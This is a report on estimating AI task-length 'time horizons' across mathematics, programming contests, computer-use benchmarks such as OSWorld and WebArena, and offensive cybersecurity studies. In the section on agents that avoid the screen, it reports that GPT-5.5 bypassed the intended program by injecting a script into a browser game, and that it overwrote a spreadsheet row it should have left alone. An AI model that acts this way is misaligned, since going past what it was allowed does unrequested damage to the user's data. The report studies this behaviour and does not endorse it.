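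On Project Euler, the gaps between the three models' 50% and 80% horizons imply slopes of about 0.8 to 1.4, all steeper than METR's assumed slope of 0.6. If other mathematics benchmarks have similar slopes, assuming 0.6 exaggerates the growth of their horizons.

Holmes and Schmitt tried a second curve as well, in which a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of human-equivalent work:

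P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

For GPT-5.4, the half-life H is 4.1 hours. Within the range of the data, this curve and METR's logistic curve are hard to tell apart, and both predict 80% success at about 1.3 hours. But for a problem that takes a person a month (160 working hours), the logistic curve predicts a success rate of about 1%, and the half-life curve predicts about one in a trillion. Results on contest problems can't show which curve is more accurate for research.

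The mathematician Timothy Gowers has made the related proposal that machines search for proofs less efficiently than people as problems get harder. Holmes and Schmitt found the opposite for most models. When human time doubled, the amount of text GPT-5.4 generated per correct answer rose by only 56%. However, this calculation leaves out problems that a model fails more than half the time. It also favors models because they write programs quickly, while programming can take up much of a person's time on Project Euler.

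### Olympiads and FrontierMath

Harder tests have since reached their ceilings too. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra don't include AIME, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a May 2026 newsletter in which Greg Burnham declares classic reasoning benchmarks dead. He argues that new tests must give up at least one of four properties: being text-only, short, easy to grade, and something human experts do better.

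The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives top school students an average of 90 minutes for each of six problems and requires full proofs. In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini solved five of the six, and IMO coordinators awarded it 35 points out of 42, according to Google DeepMind (2025). OpenAI's model got the same score. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei also announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved (InternetUA, 2026, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*).

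A perfect score on six problems sets no upper limit on a horizon. How long the problems take people is also uncertain. If 3% of contestants solved the hardest one, METR's correction would raise its length from 90 minutes to 50 hours. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says he dislikes human solving time as a measure of difficulty. He argues that many professional mathematicians would take longer than the contestants because they lack the same motivation and would try a much wider range of methods than a contest problem needs.

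FrontierMath problems take much longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem in the benchmark takes a researcher in the field several hours, and that the hardest take several days. Scores on Tier 4, the hardest section, rose quickly during 2026. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. In June, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so later scores are not comparable with earlier ones. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

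OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, but there is little sign that this explains the scores. On the original Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems. If each problem takes a mathematician 16 hours and the slope is 0.6, Astra's horizon would be about 1,130 hours, more than half a working year. It would be 135 hours with a slope of 1.2, or 495 hours with a slope of 0.6 and one more failure. If 16 hours is the right length, the score shows that the horizon is well beyond 16 hours, but not how far beyond.

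### Problems that no person had solved

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart (张, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 2026). The computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed this conjecture in 1979. It states that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?*, 2026). The determinant, which computers can calculate quickly, adds up the same products and differs only in its plus and minus signs. Proving the conjecture does not settle the better-known question of whether P equals NP.

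*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof fills a 70-page paper and roughly 73,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Three days earlier, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

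The contest trends did not predict results like these. In July 2025, after the first olympiad gold medals, Litt contrasted the 90 minutes contestants spend on a problem with the months or years that good research takes. He wrote, in the passage that Willison (2025) quoted, that it was obviously not yet clear that an AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A horizon that started at 90 minutes in July 2025 and doubled every 75 to 90 days would reach roughly 60 to 135 hours in November 2026. Even if it started ten times higher, it would reach less than a year of work.

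However, the number of years a problem has been open doesn't measure task length. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, and here nobody had. Correcting for failure would mean dividing by a success rate of zero. Many people worked on VP ≠ VNP over 47 years, but only now and then, between other projects. Some little-known problems stay open because hardly anyone has tried them.

In principle, failed attempts could give a lower bound on how long people need to solve a problem. If people had an equal chance of success in every hour and had spent 300 person-years without solving it, we could be 95% confident that the average time to a solution was more than about 100 person-years. But mathematicians don't log these hours, and their chances change as the field develops new methods. 张 reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur considers the VP ≠ VNP work far beyond the techniques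 mathematicians had before, so more hours with the old techniques might never have been enough.

A time horizon requires a success rate as well as a task length, and a single proof also doesn't provide the success rate. An AI system with a 1% chance on each problem will solve some if it tries thousands. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them in October 2026. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems the model tried. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

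For open problems, the success rate on a fixed list with a fixed budget can replace the time horizon as a measure of progress. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, favoring interesting and difficult ones. Each AI system gets $300 per problem and no human help, and must write its proof in Lean. In the first test, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four systems solved none. Repeating the test with newer models will show progress without human completion times, but the scores can't be compared with scores on software tasks.

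Progress on some open problems can be measured more finely because it is numerical. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra then helped lower it to 186. Such records show how much AI has advanced work on one problem, but records on different problems have no common unit for comparison.

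Research problems that people have already solved can have a human baseline. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours for ten problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty expert reviewers graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36, and ProofCouncil, a system built around it, solved nine for $1,888. The limit on solution length gives a rough idea of difficulty, but a short proof can take months to find. If the mathematicians who solve such problems recorded their hours, including those spent on failed approaches, it would be possible to estimate a time horizon for research mathematics.

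## Programming contests

Contest programmers write a program to solve each problem, and a judge runs it on hidden test data. Old contest problems are poor tests for a language model, because it may have seen published solutions in training. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of problems from contest and practice sites, therefore keeps adding new ones. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found signs that models may have overfitted to HumanEval, an older coding benchmark. METR used LiveCodeBench problems from November 2024 to May 2025.

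Most of the benchmark's problems come from LeetCode, where programmers practice for job interviews, and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. METR had no recorded human times, so Thomas Kwa supplied a rule of thumb based on his own interview practice: 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. METR assigned the problems in each group times ranging from half that figure to double it, so hard problems range from 20 to 80 minutes. METR is not particularly confident in the rule, which would be inaccurate if the benchmark contained many problems from Codeforces, a contest site with much harder ones.

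METR groups LiveCodeBench with software, mathematics and GPQA, where horizons were 50 to more than 200 minutes in spring 2025 and doubled every two to six months. The longest LiveCodeBench problem takes 80 minutes, so any horizon above that is an extrapolation. The estimated growth rate may also be too high, because the earliest model with a score was Claude 3 Haiku. METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better, which would have raised the start of the trend.

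### An unusually steep slope

LiveCodeBench has separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems, so METR could fit the slope by maximum likelihood instead of assuming it. The slope was much steeper than on the METR software suite, and about the same for weak and strong models.

METR calculates that if both slopes were equal, hard LiveCodeBench problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones to explain the drop in scores. If easy problems take eight minutes, hard ones would then take more than five hours, which METR considers unlikely. Under the rule of thumb, hard problems take only five times as long as easy ones.

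The same figures give a rough value for the slope. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of five is 2.3, so with a software slope of 0.6 the LiveCodeBench slope is about 1.4:

0.6 × log₂ 40 ≈ 1.4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 3.2

A difference of 3.2 in log-odds means the odds of success are about 24 times lower on hard problems. A model that solves 90% of the easy problems would solve about 27% of the hard ones, whereas a slope of 0.6 would predict 69%.

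METR suspects that hard problems differ from easy ones in more than how long they take. Many contest problems depend on one idea. A programmer who sees it may finish in 40 minutes, while one who doesn't may make no progress in five hours. A typical solving time reflects only the work of programmers who saw the idea.

Correcting for human failure could remove much of the anomaly. METR made this correction on Mock AIME but not on LiveCodeBench. If a programmer solved 96% of easy problems and 12% of hard ones, dividing the times by these success rates would widen the gap in time between easy and hard problems from fivefold to 40-fold, and the slope would match the software slope. Problems that need insight would then count as longer, and strong models would have longer horizons even though their results were the same.

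METR also tried ignoring the separate scores and assuming a slope of 0.6. Horizons grew faster under this method because it converted the high overall score of OpenAI's o4-mini into a much longer horizon. The table shows the effect on a simplified benchmark with equal numbers of 8-, 20- and 40-minute problems.

| Overall score | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
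| 80% | 1.7 hours | 47 minutes |
| 95% | 11 hours | 1.8 hours |

If the best score rose from 20% to 95%, the assumed slope would give 7.6 doublings of the time horizon and the steeper slope would give 3.9. The doubling time under the assumed slope would therefore be nearly half that under the steeper one.

### Contests with real clocks

Live contests provide new problems, a real time limit and many people attempting the same tasks. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an individual contest for school students. They get three problems on each of two days and have five hours each day to solve them. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and a program that handles only some cases earns part of that problem's 100 points. About one in 12 contestants wins a gold medal.

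OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal in 2024 but ranked sixth against 330 human contestants a year later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that the system had the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the human contestants.

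In 2026 a system from NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), ahead of the best human contestant's 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes the run, which took place during the contest, before the problems became public. For each problem, the system generated 200 candidate programs, submitted ten, and used their scores to guide the next round. The fifth and last round had 1,000 candidates. The system ran on up to 760 GPUs without internet access. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. Five later runs with a simpler procedure scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so the system would usually have beaten the top contestant.

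On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of NVIDIA's model averaged 304 points with one program per problem and 502 with 50 submissions. The threshold for gold was 438.3. METR's curve describes the chance of success on a single try, so a horizon estimated from the best of 50 submissions would be too long.

The strongest models no longer need this help. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) lets models write and run their own tests but gives them no scores until they finish. On 19 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had full marks on all 18 problems from three years of the olympiad. The 2026 problems appeared only after the models Vals AI tested were trained, so they could not have memorized those solutions.

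In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours and get no partial credit. At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best of the 139 student teams solved 11. The system needed one submission for each of 11 problems and nine submissions for the hardest, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025).

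An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals, eight of them within 45 minutes. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) calculates that the model would have placed second. It solved Problem C, which no team solved, within the first half hour, but failed on two problems that some teams solved. ICPC has scheduled the 2026 finals for April 2027, so there are no 2026 results yet.

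About a dozen of the world's best contest programmers compete in Japan at AtCoder's World Tour Finals. In the heuristic division, contestants work on a single optimization problem and keep improving their programs until time runs out. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5% after ten hours, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

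The 2026 contest lasted two days, and contestants could not submit overnight and had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026). The organizers chose a problem they hoped would suit humans, but OpenAI's system won easily, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The next day it also won the algorithm division, where problems have exact solutions, by solving all five in seven hours. Two of those problems went unsolved by all 12 human finalists. The system usually finished earlier contests in under an hour, but this time one problem took it about three hours and another even longer. OpenAI sponsored the event.

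### Turning ranks and solving times into a horizon

Contest ranks don't measure how long problems take people to solve. OpenAI's system rose from the 49th percentile at the IOI to the 98th in one year, but converting that into doublings of the time horizon requires knowing how much longer the harder problems take people. Ranks also depend on who enters, and they can't show improvement beyond first place.

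Codeforces ratings depend less on a single field. The site rates contestants much as chess players are rated, and it gives problems a difficulty on the same scale. A contestant with rating R has roughly this chance of solving a problem of difficulty D during a contest:

P(success) = 1/(1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

This formula is METR's logistic curve with difficulty in place of the logarithm of task length, so a rating is a 50% horizon measured in human skill. To convert a rating into minutes, researchers would need to know how long contestants of a single skill level take to solve problems of each difficulty. By this formula, a contestant rated 2,000 has a 0.3% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, so researchers would have very few solution times for hard problems.

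Records of solving times are closer to the data needed to estimate a time horizon. The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) lists the minute at which each team solved each problem.

| Problem | First solved | Teams that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| L | Minute 6 | 138 |
| K | Minute 69 | 72 |
| E | Minute 113 | 20 |
| G | Minute 270 | 2 |
| C | Never | 0 |

But these times run from the start of the contest, and three people can work on different problems at once. The winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved Problem L at minute 19 and Problem F at minute 20, but it may have spent more than a minute on Problem F.

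Failed attempts make a problem's length even harder to estimate. Seven teams submitted a solution to Problem G and two succeeded, the first after 4.5 hours. Dividing 4.5 hours by a success rate of two in seven gives a length of about 16 team-hours. If all 139 teams count as having tried, the length is about 313 team-hours. The larger figure is surely too high, since many teams probably spent no time on Problem G, but the smaller one omits teams that worked on it and submitted nothing.

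Contest organizers could reduce this uncertainty by recording when each person starts and stops work on a problem, which would be much better evidence than one programmer's rule of thumb. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, can estimate how long a problem typically takes from the times of both the people who solved it and the people who gave up.

Even with accurate times, a model's results on single problems would vary widely. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 at a medium reasoning setting, with one attempt per problem. The model averaged 67 points on one IOI problem and 25 on another, although human contestants averaged 37 or 38 on both. A time horizon estimated from a single contest, which has only five to 12 problems, would therefore be very uncertain.

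Everyone's score in an optimization contest improves with time, so researchers can also estimate how long the best person needs to match an AI system's final score. In 2025 Dębiak overtook OpenAI's model near the end, so the model's result was equivalent to roughly ten hours of a top programmer's work. In 2026 no one caught up, and Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days. If he meant three more days, for a total of five, and each day had ten working hours, the result was equivalent to 50 hours, or 2.3 doublings in a year.

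This break-even time compares one AI result with one exceptional person on one problem, so it is not a 50% horizon. The 2026 estimate is also only a guess, which organizers could replace with a measurement by letting some finalists keep working after the contest ends.

### What remains measurable

As in mathematics, a perfect score gives only a lower bound on the model's success rate on similar problems. If the 18 olympiad problems are independent samples of such problems, solving all of them implies with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 85%.

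Harder problems can extend the time scale only if people can solve them. The two AtCoder problems that no finalist solved have no human time, but the contest allowed only seven hours. With a week for each problem, some finalists might solve them and provide those longer times.

Models with equal scores can still differ in cost and token use. On Vals AI's tests, Gemini 4 Argon used about 8.2 million tokens (pieces of text) per test and GPT-6 Astra used fewer than one million, although their costs were similar, at $5.31 and $6.50. Models would also still have room to improve under a spending limit. Among those that cost less than $1 per test, the best score was 62%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Researchers could use problems with known human completion times to track the time horizon of models at that price, even after more expensive models have solved all the problems.

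## Computer and browser use

Models receive and answer mathematics and contest problems as text, but most office work is done in programs that people operate with a screen, mouse and keyboard. AI systems that operate such programs, called computer-use agents, had the shortest time horizons in METR's July 2025 comparison. METR estimated these horizons from two benchmarks, OSWorld for desktop programs and WebArena for websites.

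*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, also titled *OSWorld*, gives the example of duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. The agent sees a screenshot, writes a command such as a key press or a click at certain coordinates, and sees the next screenshot. When the agent declares it has finished, a script inspects the computer, for example by checking the saved file.

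In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing a store's web pages. They wrote 812 tasks, such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo. An agent can view a page as a screenshot or read the page's structure as text, in which every button and link has a number. To put an item in the shopping cart, it only has to give the number of the right button.

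### METR's two-minute estimate

Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt every OSWorld task. The students had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. Their median time per task was 112 seconds, and they got 72.36% of the tasks right. METR took its task lengths from the published distribution of these times and the agents' scores from a public leaderboard.

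The estimate is easy to reproduce if every task counts as equally long. Dividing 112 seconds by the students' success rate gives 155 seconds of human work per correct result. The best agents scored a little over 40% in May 2025, according to Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* With METR's assumed slope of 0.6, a score of 40% gives

log₂(h/155) = ln(0.40/0.60)/0.6 ≈ −0.68

so the horizon h is 155 × 2^(−0.68), or about 97 seconds. Allowing for different task lengths hardly changes this. If OSWorld's easy, medium and hard tasks typically take 30, 110 and 400 seconds, the horizon is about 90 seconds.

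METR put the time horizon for computer use at about two minutes in March 2025, 40 to 100 times shorter than the horizons for software and reasoning. With a similar doubling time, computer use was roughly two years behind them.

For WebArena, METR took human times from published traces, which are step-by-step records of people doing the tasks. Zhou and colleagues had five graduate students do 170 of the tasks. The students averaged 110 seconds per task and succeeded on 78.24%. When Xie and colleagues timed people on 100 WebArena tasks, the median was 35 seconds and the success rate was 88%. A few very slow tasks can raise an average far above the median, but using one figure instead of the other would still change WebArena horizons threefold.

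METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it could not check the slope it had assumed. Xie and colleagues published one breakdown by length, for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4V. It completed 16.8% of tasks that took people less than a minute, 13.1% of those that took one to three minutes and 4.6% of longer ones. With the typical times above, these rates give a slope between 0.3 and 0.4, which is shallower than METR assumed but above its cut-off of 0.25. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single weak agent, and a few of that agent's successes were on tasks that were impossible by design, where the right response was to give up.

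### Clicking as an explanation

METR suggested that poor tools for controlling the screen might explain the short horizons. Xie and colleagues had examined 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V agents and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often wrote a sensible plan and then clicked in the wrong place.

Clicking is probably not the main obstacle, because horizons were also short on WebArena, as METR pointed out. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested there chose buttons by number, so they could not miss the one they chose. The best of them, built on GPT-4, completed only 14.41% of the tasks. Some of the failures were misjudgments. When the instructions told GPT-4 to stop if a task was impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible.

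Xie and colleagues also gave the same model different kinds of help on OSWorld, which allows a more direct test.

| What GPT-4V received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 5.26% |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes around buttons and fields | 11.77% |
| Screenshot and a text list of buttons and fields with their positions | 12.17% |

The rise from 5.26% to 12.17% makes the horizon about three times longer by METR's formula. The formula is unreliable at such low scores, and the help was imperfect because the numbered boxes clutter the screen in spreadsheets, which have many cells. Even so, a threefold gain is small compared with a gap of 40 to 100 times. An attempt with an inaccurate click would often have failed even if the click had been accurate.

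Clicking errors cause even fewer failures by newer agents. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures on OSWorld, WebArena and three other web benchmarks. They judged 122 to be genuine and traced only nine of those to a wrong position or control. In 36 cases the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times though the screen never changed. Planning errors, such as ignoring part of the instructions, accounted for another 43. Reviewers often disagreed about the cause of a failure, so these counts are approximate, but clicking errors would have to be several times more common to be the main cause.

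### Scores above the human mark

In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, released a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified. The lab fixed more than 300 problems, including ambiguous instructions, websites that had changed and unreliable scoring.

Ho had expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025, but leading models were still between 79% and 83.5% in June 2026. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, working from the screen alone. The best agent system of any kind scored 90.2%. Both scores are well above the students' 72.36%, although the students were new to the software and the tasks have since changed.

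A score of 86% gives a horizon of 21 minutes under the same assumptions that gave 97 seconds for 40%. A slope of 1.2 would instead give a horizon of seven minutes and a doubling time of about eight months between May 2025 and August 2026. A slope of 0.4 would give an hour and a doubling time of less than three months. The OSWorld-Verified scores therefore show that the horizon is now well over two minutes, but they give only a rough estimate of its length.

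The tasks limit what such a horizon means. Epoch AI found that most need fewer than ten clicks or text entries, and that success often depends on interpreting ambiguous instructions. It also warns that the benchmark is not stable over time because XLANG Lab keeps changing it. Part of the rise since 2025 may therefore come from those changes.

Faulty scoring remains even in the corrected version of OSWorld, where Dong and colleagues found that 10 of 57 recorded failures (17.5%) were wrong. In eight of these, the agent had found a valid solution that the checking script did not recognize. Another task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On WebArena, 5 of 23 recorded failures (21.7%) were wrong, all because the scoring rejected acceptable answers.

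If 17.5% of all OSWorld failures were graded wrongly, a score of 40% should be 50.5%, which raises the horizon from 97 seconds to 158. A score of 86% should be 88.5%, which raises the horizon from 21 minutes to 27. The true correction for strong agents is probably larger, because as agents improve, they fail fewer of the tasks that can be done but still fail the impossible ones. Correcting for failures wrongly graded as passes would shorten the horizons, but Dong and colleagues did not look for them.

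### Agents that avoid the screen

An agent can often complete a desktop task without using the program a person would use. Xie and colleagues saw an agent do this in 2024. It was told to cut a video clip with the image editor GIMP, but it typed a command for a different program. According to Epoch AI, many OSWorld tasks do not need a graphical interface. Even an agent restricted to the mouse and keyboard can bypass the usual program by opening a terminal window and typing commands there.

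Models differ widely in how much they use code instead of the visible interface. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces XLANG Lab's successor to OSWorld, compares the methods of several models on 108 long tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or programming interfaces on 71% of the tasks, and mainly through the visible interface on 5%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the shares were 14% and 27%, and it mixed the two methods on most of the rest. In a task built around the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, GPT-5.5 injected a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys.

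Neither approach was clearly better, as GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 15. Code is fast, but it can bypass rules that the program would have enforced or made obvious. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

Such shortcuts make time horizons harder to interpret, because the human times come from people working by hand. If a person needs an hour to copy 200 entries between two programs, an agent that does it with a ten-line script gets credit for an hour-long task. Its horizon then partly reflects its coding ability, which was already far ahead of its ability to work through the screen. This is reasonable for measuring how much computer work an agent can take over, but it would overstate progress on programs that an agent can operate only through the screen.

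### Computer work that takes hours

A typical task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim for a conference trip. It must read the reimbursement rules, find the receipts in an email account, check them against bank records, look up the employee number in an old claim, and fill in and submit the form. One agent took 493 steps and still got some details wrong.

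*OSWorld 2.0* counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every one of its checks, of which there are about 27 per task. The highest completion rate in June 2026 was 20.6%, by Claude Opus 4.8. *OSWorld 2.0* also reports completion rates by task length, which the original benchmark's leaderboard does not.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% |
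| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

These figures are enough to fit METR's curve. If typical tasks in the five groups take 25, 65, 110, 150 and 240 minutes, the curve for GPT-5.5 has a slope of about 0.6 and gives a horizon of about eight minutes. However, GPT-5.5 completed so few tasks that the slope could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1. The horizon is also an extrapolation, because it is shorter than nearly all the tasks.

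XLANG Lab and its collaborators conclude that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partially to computer use. They sorted tasks by the average partial credit that five models earned, and found that 44% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were hard for the models, while only 11% were easy. In one travel-booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page. A person can close it easily, but an agent clicks where it was in the last screenshot. However, a time horizon requires only that success rates fall, on average, as tasks get longer. The completion rates in the table do fall, about as steeply as METR's formula predicts with a slope of 0.6.

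Comparing the old and new benchmarks gives another check on the slope, because the right slope should give a model the same horizon on both. METR noted that two benchmarks in the same domain can provide a rough estimate of the slope, although differences between their tasks can distort the result. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where most tasks are shorter than its horizon, and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where most are longer.

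| Assumed slope | Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified | Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43 minutes | 7 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 0.6 | 17 minutes | 15 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 1.2 | 7 minutes | 29 minutes | 73 minutes |

The two horizons for Opus 4.8 nearly agree at METR's slope of 0.6. This could partly be luck, since the benchmarks have different tasks, human timers and standards for success. Still, a horizon of about 15 minutes in June 2026 fits both results.

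The last column uses a later score. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a copy of the leaderboard, has Claude Opus 5 at 44.33%, ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.25%. Because Opus 5's score is close to 50%, its horizon is about an hour with any of the three slopes. The benchmark has only 108 tasks, so chance alone could put that horizon anywhere between 40 and 105 minutes.

### How firm is the one-hour estimate?

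The human times for OSWorld 2.0 are less precise than METR's. Two people timed each task but recorded only a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes or two to five hours, and XLANG Lab combined the midpoints. There is no published human success rate under the same strict scoring. If skilled people often missed one of the 27 checks, METR's correction for failure would increase the estimated human times and raise the horizon.

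OSWorld 2.0 is also stricter than a typical desktop task because an agent must pass every check. Opus 5 earned 77.67% of the available partial credit while completing fewer than half of the tasks. Partial credit can't replace completion in the formula, because an agent can earn it on the easy parts of a task it could never finish.

Step limits can also lower scores. Opus 4.7 earned about 49% partial credit with up to 500 steps. With 150 steps, it earned 20.3%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, while GPT-5.5, which often does several things in one step, lost only about three points.

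The software around a model also affects its time horizon. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026), three copies of a model share the work. One chooses the next subtask, another carries it out through the screen or the command line, and a third checks the result but can't change anything. On 34 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, this raised Opus 4.7's completion rate from 20.0% to 34.3%, which by METR's formula more than doubles its horizon. The difference is only about five tasks, but the method also raised the completion rate of a weaker model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, from 2.8% to 8.3% on the full benchmark.

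Together these uncertainties could easily shift the estimate by a factor of two or three, but not by enough to bring it back to two minutes. The estimated horizon for computer use grew from two minutes in March 2025 to about an hour in August 2026. That is five doublings in 17 months, or one every three to four months. Software horizons grew at a similar rate over the same period.

The gap between computer use and software has therefore not closed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, 11 times as long as Opus 5's horizon for computer use. The software horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November, a working week, is nearly 40 times as long as Opus 5's. A gap of 11 to 40 times would be narrower than the 40 to 100 times that METR found in 2025, but errors in the human completion times on either side could account for the whole difference.

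## Offensive cybersecurity tasks

METR derived its computer-use horizons from benchmarks that other researchers had designed for other purposes. Three studies set out to measure a time horizon directly in offensive cybersecurity, the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Two of them got human completion times from security professionals. The three studies' main horizon estimates range from six minutes to more than three hours, for models released less than a year apart.

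Many offensive cybersecurity tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a practice system with a deliberate weakness. These challenges are well suited to measuring time horizons because a program can check the flag and some competitions record how quickly people found it. METR's software suite also includes some cybersecurity tasks, so software and cyber horizons are not entirely separate measurements.

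### Three sets of tasks and times

The first estimate came from a self-funded hobby project, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. The shortest tasks were terminal commands that an expert types in about a second, and the longest was a competition challenge that the first team solved after 25 hours. Competition records supplied human times for only the 40 Cybench tasks. Peters, a software engineer, estimated the rest, mostly with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and relied on the AI more heavily as the challenges got longer and more complex. The best models had a horizon of about six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months since 2019.

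Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, published a more careful study in early 2026. It used seven benchmarks: the five that Peters used, plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which contain vulnerabilities from real software (Clark 2026, *Import AI 452*). Ten offensive-security professionals calibrated the human times for 291 tasks. The horizon was 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time was 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024.

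The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses its own suite of short, self-contained tasks and measures time horizons at 80% reliability instead of 50%. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts did more than a third of the tasks while being timed and estimated how long the others would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

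| | Peters | Lyptus | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552 from five benchmarks | 291 from seven benchmarks | Its own suite, 96 tasks by July 2026 |
| Human times | First-solve times for 40 tasks, estimates for the rest | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | Over a third timed, expert estimates for the rest |
| Success threshold | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Limit per attempt | 15 or 25 tool calls | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
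| Example horizon | 6 minutes (best models, mid-2025) | 3.2 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

### From six minutes to three hours

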